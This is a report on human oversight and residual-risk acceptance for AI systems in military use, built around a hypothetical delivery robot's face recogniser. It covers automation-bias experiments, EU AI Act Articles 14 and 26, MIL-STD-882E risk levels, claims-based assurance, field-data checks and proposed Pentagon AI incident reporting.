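In an experiment on training reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The instructors told all the students that the aid could fail. One group also saw it miss two of ten faults in practice, while it worked perfectly for the other group.

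In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice greatly reduced errors of omission at the first miss. By the second, the group without practice had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore helped mainly by letting people learn from a simulated failure before they met a real one. Without such training, the robots' operators could first learn this lesson after a package has gone to a stranger.

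The practice did not reduce errors of commission. After seeing the aid miss faults, students watched more closely for missed faults but checked its diagnoses no more carefully than before. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor more closely when the aid was silent. Operators therefore need practice with both kinds of failure, which is why the robots' training list has separate exercises for each.

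Operators can still miss an error after checking the relevant information. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at all the information needed to disprove it. Requiring operators to open the recipient's photograph would produce a record that they had opened it, but would not ensure that they compared the faces.

Bahner and colleagues tested the students on the same day as the training, so their results do not show how long the benefit lasts. A later experiment on a similar task left a week between training and testing. Differences in trust acquired in training disappeared during the test session, and people who had practised only with missed faults did badly when the system misdiagnosed a fault. Neither experiment followed working operators through months of mostly correct output, the condition that matters for a recogniser in service. A programme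 has to measure the decline for itself, for example by planting errors one, three and six months after the course.

General education about AI is less effective at helping operators catch errors than practice with a particular system's failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent and the others scored 85 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

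If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent did, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors immune to the errors, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

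A change to the display improved the scores of similarly trained doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases, three with planted errors. Half of them also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating helps only if the other models do not make the same mistake. In the case of the robots, a second recogniser trained on the same synthetic pictures might give a green light to the same stranger.

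*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is compatible with the life-support experiment, where practice reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. Stein similarly concludes that aviation training works better when pilots experience deliberately introduced failures than when instructors only warn them, but that some bias remains.

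### Why training ranks last

The Department of Defense puts training in the least effective class of safety measures. Training leaves the hazard in place and depends on a person to remember and apply it every time. It must be repeated for each new recruit, and its effect may fade as the machine keeps being right. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) uses a similar ranking from workplace safety that places training fourth of five, above only protective equipment. It also repeats an old irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the more training its operators need for the rare occasions when they must step in.

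The robot figures support the ranking. With high dependence, the operator misses 55 per cent of wrong matches, and one mission in 182 ends in a wrong delivery. Training that halved the misses would reduce this to one in 364. Even with no improvement in the operator's miss rate, a passcode lock that failed independently once in 1,000 times would reduce it to about one in 182,000.

People who defend a larger role for operators reply that there are some errors that only a person can catch. A lock cannot detect that the recipient has collapsed, and a conventional program cannot compare two faces, which is why the developers needed a learned recogniser. Engineers also have to imagine a failure before they can build a device to guard against it, whereas an operator may recognise one that nobody foresaw.

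This justifies keeping a person in the system, but not relying on training alone. The person helps by having different evidence from the AI and using it independently, and designers largely determine whether that happens. *Lessons Learnt* recommends that operators form their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion. The robots' screen could show the live picture and the photograph first, and the match only after the operator has answered. The robot would have to wait while the operator compares the two images, since the operator already has too little time to abort a moving robot. Even this may not be enough, because the physicians in the dermatology experiment also answered first and still gave up a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

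### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or market it under their name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

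Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a number of training hours or a maximum miss rate, so a deployer could technically meet the training duty with a course like the one the 44 doctors took.

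Under the 2024 text, both articles apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Suppliers should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original dates. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could apply to a commercial delivery robot but not to one used only by a navy.

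Johnsen and Park think oversight is too narrow an aim and prefer "meaningful human control", which also requires organisation, staffing and technology that keep people able to prevent accidents. Under that standard, putting a knowledgeable operator in the driver's seat would not have been enough for Uber's group to meet its duty.

Article 14 generally forbids deployers of AI that identifies people at a distance from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If the robots' recogniser fell under this rule, and each person independently missed one error in ten, adding the second check would cut wrong deliveries from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If the second person could see that the first had approved the match, high dependence between them would make the rate about one in 1,800. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than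 individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag, so the two checkers should work from separate screens without seeing each other's answers.

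## How the remaining risk is judged, accepted and reviewed in service

Even with two independent checkers, the robots would sometimes deliver to the wrong person, and somebody has to decide whether to send them out anyway. Engineers use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains once safety measures are in place. MIL-STD-882E defines three related terms, though not residual risk itself, and a programme records all three for each hazard.

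### Initial, target and event risk

Initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard. It stays fixed, so later readers can compare it with what the safety measures achieved. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach with those measures. Event risk applies to a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or fielding (when units receive the system for use).

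Event risk is closest to residual risk because it counts only the measures that exist on the day of the event. Suppose a wrong delivery has an initial risk of 1C (High), and engineers expect a new package lock to reduce it to 1E (Medium). If the lock is not ready in time for a street trial, the event risk of that trial is still High. The programme could use harmless packages, which would lower the severity for that event only.

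A system may need many event assessments during its life, and AI increases the number. The Department of Defense defines software as a combination of computer instructions and data, so a new file of network weights creates a new configuration. An official's acceptance of the risk from one version of a recogniser therefore does not necessarily cover the next version.

### Who accepts the risk

An official must accept each known risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition instructions, the risk level determines which official makes the decision.

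| Risk level | Who may accept it | Role of the users' representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, the senior procurement official of a military department | Must formally agree first |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Must formally agree first |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | Takes part, but need not formally agree |

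When a system is fielded, the users' representative is the command or agency that formally represents its users. In a test, the representative is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. In both cases, the representative must be at the same level as the official who accepts the risk. The pedestrians around the robots bear most of the danger but have no representative of their own.

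The arrangement gives programmes a reason to grade hazards leniently. Moving a wrong delivery from level D to level E changes the risk from Serious to Medium. The decision then passes to the programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, and the users no longer have to agree.

The hazard tracking system provides some protection against this. Besides the fields used in the robots' worksheet, it records each event risk, the measures engineers considered but did not choose, the hazard's current status and every acceptance decision. Both the contractor and the government can read it. The government also keeps the configuration and documents behind each acceptance for the life of the system, so an investigator can find out what the official knew.

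Training and warnings never count as eliminating a hazard, so the entry for a wrong delivery must still have a risk code even if every operator catches all the planted errors.

### Why learned software is High by default

A programme that leaves out some of the required analysis and testing must record the software's contribution to risk according to the software criticality index: High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. At index 1, the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk.

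With conventional software, the manager can usually pay for the missing analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam think code analysis of a trained network is probably impossible. If so, the manager no longer has that option, and the programme has to seek acceptance of a High risk or change the design.

The default rating reflects an incomplete analysis, not an estimate of how often the software fails, so a recogniser that errs once in ten missions gets the same rating as one that errs once in ten million. This is a sensible precaution when nobody can examine how a function works, but developers get no credit for improving the function. If every serious use of AI gets the same rating, officials may also find it hard to tell which High risks they should refuse to accept.

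A programme that completes the required tasks still has to judge what the software adds to the risk. For a defect that could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, an appendix to the standard suggests counting the independent interlocks or human actions that could still prevent the mishap. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. This method gives every safeguard equal weight, so an operator who misses half of the recogniser's mistakes counts the same as an interlock that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

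### Testing the proposed remedies

Nagy and Sivapragasam's main proposal is to give the AI less authority by moving the recogniser to software control category 3, where its index is 2. The default rating for missing analysis then falls from High to Serious, and the program executive officer, rather than the acquisition executive, decides whether to accept the risk. The recogniser still makes as many mistakes as before, so the lower rating is justified only if the redundant safeguards that category 3 requires actually work. The officer should therefore ask for test results from the safeguards as well as from the recogniser.

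Nagy and Sivapragasam also offer AI-specific questions for developers to answer when the usual analysis does not fit. For example, could a corrupted message or database query reach the algorithm, and would the algorithm need extra training data to handle it? Can the developers obtain enough of that data, and would it resemble real corruption? Will an outside body review the training and test data? These questions can uncover hazards, but they have no pass mark. According to the appendix, any tailored set of tasks should also meet or exceed the standard ones. A programme that replaced code analysis with a questionnaire would have to persuade its military department that the two were equally rigorous.

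In claims-based assurance, developers state what must be true for the system to be acceptably safe, then assemble the evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for the Pentagon. Its top-level claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers break this claim into smaller ones and plan the evidence. They then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the argument, and monitor it once it is in service.

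The safety argument for the robots might include the claims below. The figures are illustrative. The lock opens only when it reads an electronic key that the recipient carries.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser picks the wrong person in no more than 1 mission in 100 | Tests on unfamiliar people in each kind of weather | A new model, city or season |
| The operator misses no more than half of those errors | Planted errors during ordinary shifts | A changed screen, or more robots per operator |
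| The lock opens for the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 attempts | 30,000 trials without a failure | Wear, or a technician who leaves the lock in maintenance mode |
| The lock does not fail more often when the recogniser errs | A review showing separate sensors, power and software | An update that lets a confident match open the lock |

This layout is better than the default rating because it takes evidence into account and shows what is missing. The last claim is easy to overlook in a list of test results, but the other claims are much weaker without it. The third column can also serve as a list of reasons to reopen the decision.

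Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable and to set its own methods and roles. They report no trial of the framework on a real programme. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that the US military services have no joint standard for the evidence such an argument needs, including sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial testing. If the Air Force certified an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would not have to review the Air Force's evidence before adapting the AI for ships' turbines.

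Claims-based assurance leaves the existing safety process in place, so a well-argued case cannot by itself remove a High rating. It can, however, give the responsible official a better basis for deciding whether to accept that rating.

### The robots' risk with an independent lock

An independent guard reduces wrong deliveries as well as paperwork. Suppose ten robots together make 10,000 deliveries a year, and the recogniser picks the wrong person in 100 of them. At the joint error rates from the previous section, the robots would make 10 wrong deliveries a year if the operator's misses are independent of the recogniser's errors (1 in 1,000), and 50 if they are not (1 in 200).

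The electronic lock opens for the wrong person once in 10,000 attempts. Adding it reduces the expected number of wrong deliveries to 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 a year (one in 1,000 years), or to 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 a year (one in 200 years).

To place these results in the risk matrix, a programme needs numerical definitions of the probability levels. In the standard's optional set, level A starts at 0.1, B at 0.01, C at 0.001 and D at one in a million, and anything lower is level E. Programmes may count probability per mission, per year, per item or over another period. The table gives the results for the lower and higher joint error rates, on the assumption that each robot lasts ten years.

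| Period | Recogniser and operator only | With the electronic lock |
|---|---|---|
| One mission | 0.001 or 0.005: level C, High | 0.0000001 or 0.0000005: level E, Medium |
| The fleet's year, or one robot's life | 10 or 50: level A, High | 0.001 or 0.005: level C, High |
| The fleet's ten-year life | 100 or 500: level A, High | 0.01 or 0.05: level B, High |

The same robots with the same lock are a Medium risk per mission and a High risk per year. The standard's verbal descriptions could support a third rating, Serious, because a 1 in 1,000 chance during a robot's life fits level D, "unlikely, but possible", quite well. A programme could therefore choose which official approves the risk by changing the period over which it assesses that risk.

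Grading the risk per mission makes it look smallest and is the least informative option, because doubling the number of missions would double the expected deaths without changing the grade. The programme should set the period over which it grades the risk before it has any results, and write the expected number of wrong deliveries a year beside the risk code.

The reduction also depends on the lock being no more likely to fail when the recogniser and the operator have both made a mistake. A recipient might lend the key to a sister who looks very similar, and she could then get past the recogniser, the operator and the lock. If one in 100 of the wrong matches that get past the operator is like this, wrong deliveries rise to about 0.1 or 0.5 a year, a hundred times the original estimates. Further improvements to the lock's electronics would then make almost no difference, and the programme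 would do better to stop people lending keys.

The operator's dependence on the recogniser matters less once the lock is in place. It still multiplies the risk by five, but the higher and lower figures fall in the same cell of the matrix for every period in the table. Without a lock, it raises the number of people who receive a dangerous package from 10 to 50.

### Comparing the forecast with field data

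The forecast was 100 misidentifications a year. Suppose staff compare every delivery attempt with an independent record and count 130. If the errors are independent and the true rate is still 1 in 100, a count of 130 or more would occur in only about 0.2 per cent of years. The 95 per cent range for the true annual number is about 109 to 154. The forecast is probably wrong, so the programme must reassess the risk.

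Errors may not be independent, though. If one lookalike lives beside a regular route, the recogniser may make the same mistake every week. If errors came in groups of five, a count of 130 would occur by chance in about 11 per cent of years. Such a count would still need investigating, because a repeated mistake at a known address is a hazard that engineers can fix.

The matrix is too coarse to show the change. The robots without a lock would make 13 wrong deliveries instead of 10 if the operator still misses a tenth of the errors, or 65 instead of 50 if the operator misses half, and the risk code would stay the same in both cases. The standard is ambiguous about whether officials must then accept the revised risk. One paragraph requires them to do so whenever field data show that the risk is higher or lower than they had recognised. The next mentions only new hazards and known hazards whose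 risk *level* has risen. A programme can avoid this ambiguity by adopting the first, broader rule in its safety plan.

Waiting a year for the answer is also slow. Staff could check every quarter, when they expect 25 errors, and raise an alarm at 38 or more. If the error rate had not changed, a quarter would trigger the alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the true rate had risen by 30 per cent, the chance of an alarm would be only about 19 per cent in each quarter and about 57 per cent over a year. Staff therefore need to watch the running total as well as each quarter's count.

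Field data are much less useful for checking the lock. Even if the operator misses half of the recogniser's errors, the lock faces only about 50 wrong recipients a year. Ten years without a failure would be reassuring, but would support a failure rate of no better than about 1 in 170, far from the claimed 1 in 10,000. The claim would still depend on the bench trials and on nobody lending keys.

### New models, places and missions

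A programme should reassess risk when it knows that something has changed, without waiting for errors to accumulate. After a system is fielded, the Department of Defense requires programme offices to consider changes in interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, as well as data on mishaps and the system's condition. Risk staff must hear about these changes, for example by taking part in the process that approves new configurations. Kapusta and colleagues also call for reassessment at regular intervals and whenever someone identifies a risk that the original argument may have missed.

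Suppose the robots made 1,000 of their 10,000 deliveries in a district they had not served before, and misidentified 40 people there and 90 everywhere else. The error rate was 1% in the old districts, as forecast, but 4% in the new one. The operator could not detect this difference from the annual total of 130 without a record of where each error occurred.

At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, argued that nobody should assume a system developed for one setting will work in another. As an example, she said that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, had expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses, which bend in the middle.

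In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to the company, the car had identified both halves of the bus, but the rear half then blocked the car's view of the front half. The car kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front half and braked too late. Nobody was hurt, and Cruise recalled 300 cars to correct the software.

Cruise had tested cars in San Francisco for years before the crash, so the city was not new to the company. The crash is better evidence that a system can carry an untested assumption into wider use, in this case that a vehicle moves as one rigid piece. A review triggered only by expansion to a new city might have missed that assumption. Analysts could also ask which vehicles, people and objects in an area differ from those in the test data, and ask again as the fleet covers more streets.

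A new mission can change the risk even if the software, robots and city stay the same. The robots' recogniser detects the side profile of a standing person, but if a unit sends the robots to carry medical supplies to casualties, many recipients will be lying down. Error rates from earlier deliveries would then be weak evidence of how well the recogniser would work. A more dangerous package could also make other hazards, such as a collision, more severe.

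Developers may replace a model before reviewers have finished reviewing it. In January 2026 the US defence secretary ordered officials to have the latest AI models ready for use within 30 days of their public release. Courtney reports that getting permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. The order also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The rules on accepting safety risk come largely from departmental instructions, so it seems the board could waive some of them.

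The memorandum argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a particular system, since soldiers can also die waiting for better equipment. An official needs estimates of both risks to compare them, and the new model's error rates are part of those estimates. The robot programme could use the limits described earlier, under which a new recogniser needs only a fixed set of tests unless it performs worse in some kind of weather.

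Programmes will have to write many of these triggers themselves. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, applied the Pentagon's planning rules for software to an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme. They found weak or missing directions on when to retrain a model, how to trace its origins and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. They examined documents rather than working programmes, so some offices may already have good local rules.

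### Whether the risk equation omits people and organisations

All the calculations so far combine the probability of an event with its consequences. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) argue that this leaves out how well the technology, the people and the organisation fit together. They reviewed standards and research on risk evaluation and found no equation with an explicit term for this fit.

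Socio-technical alignment is a proposed variable that ranges from above 0 to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged. A lower value means that the system's social and technical parts fit together well and reduce the risk, while a higher value means that they fit badly and increase it. The three components of the variable are the AI's transparency, the operators' competence and trust in the AI, and the strength of the organisation's training and safety culture.

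One example is an AI that warns operators when leaking hydrogen is likely to reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Engineers add one component to monitor the AI and another to check its inputs. A conventional analysis would typically show a lower risk, because the AI now misses fewer leaks. But operators may not understand the monitor, or may not know what to do when it contradicts the AI. If the organisation does not change its training and procedures, the extra safeguards could increase the risk.

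The robot example supports part of this argument, because the difference between 10 and 50 wrong deliveries comes entirely from how the operator responds to the recogniser's mistakes.

However, with a joint test, that difference already appears in the ordinary equation as a higher probability. If analysts started from 50 and then multiplied by 1.5 for poor alignment, they would count part of the problem twice. If they started from 10, the largest permitted multiplier would give only 20. A single factor for the whole system also cannot represent a display that helps operators catch wrong matches but makes them abort more correct deliveries.

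Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the usual equation can already include these effects, though analysts may then neglect them. They also accept that their example does not validate the variable, and that they have not settled how to measure or weight its three components. Until someone settles this, the components are more useful as questions to ask about each probability than as a number. For example, an official could ask whether the operator's miss rate was obtained with this screen, these operators and this workload, and reopen the assessment if any of them changed.

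### Reporting military AI incidents

One programme's field data can reveal a fault that other programmes share, but only if somebody collects the reports. Pentagon programme offices must currently help investigate the two most serious classes of mishap. A vision model's wrong match is not a mishap if an operator catches it, so other users of the same model may never hear of it.

In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a central programme for reporting, tracking and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the military. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that no federal programme yet monitors them comprehensively. The proposal covers events in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or materially declines in performance.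 On a plain reading, a wrong match that was caught could qualify, because it could have harmed someone.

Under the draft, service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected reports. The draft does not define harm or make clear who would have to report. Its protection for contractors is also narrow, because someone who reports in good faith would be protected only from adverse contract action taken "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein suggests companies might become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models.

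The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. It began in the draft annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill in the text dated 8 December. The reporting programme will take effect only if Congress includes it in the act it finally passes.

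*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate, narrower bill that would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them, and vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding them to be material. The bill would probably not cover a small company that supplied the robots' recogniser, even if its product misidentified many people.

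Either scheme would depend on people being willing to report. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding staff for having no accidents can encourage them to hide the ones they have. A contractor whose fee depended on a low count of wrong matches would also be tempted to hide them.

The Pentagon would also need staff to read the reports and act on them. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).
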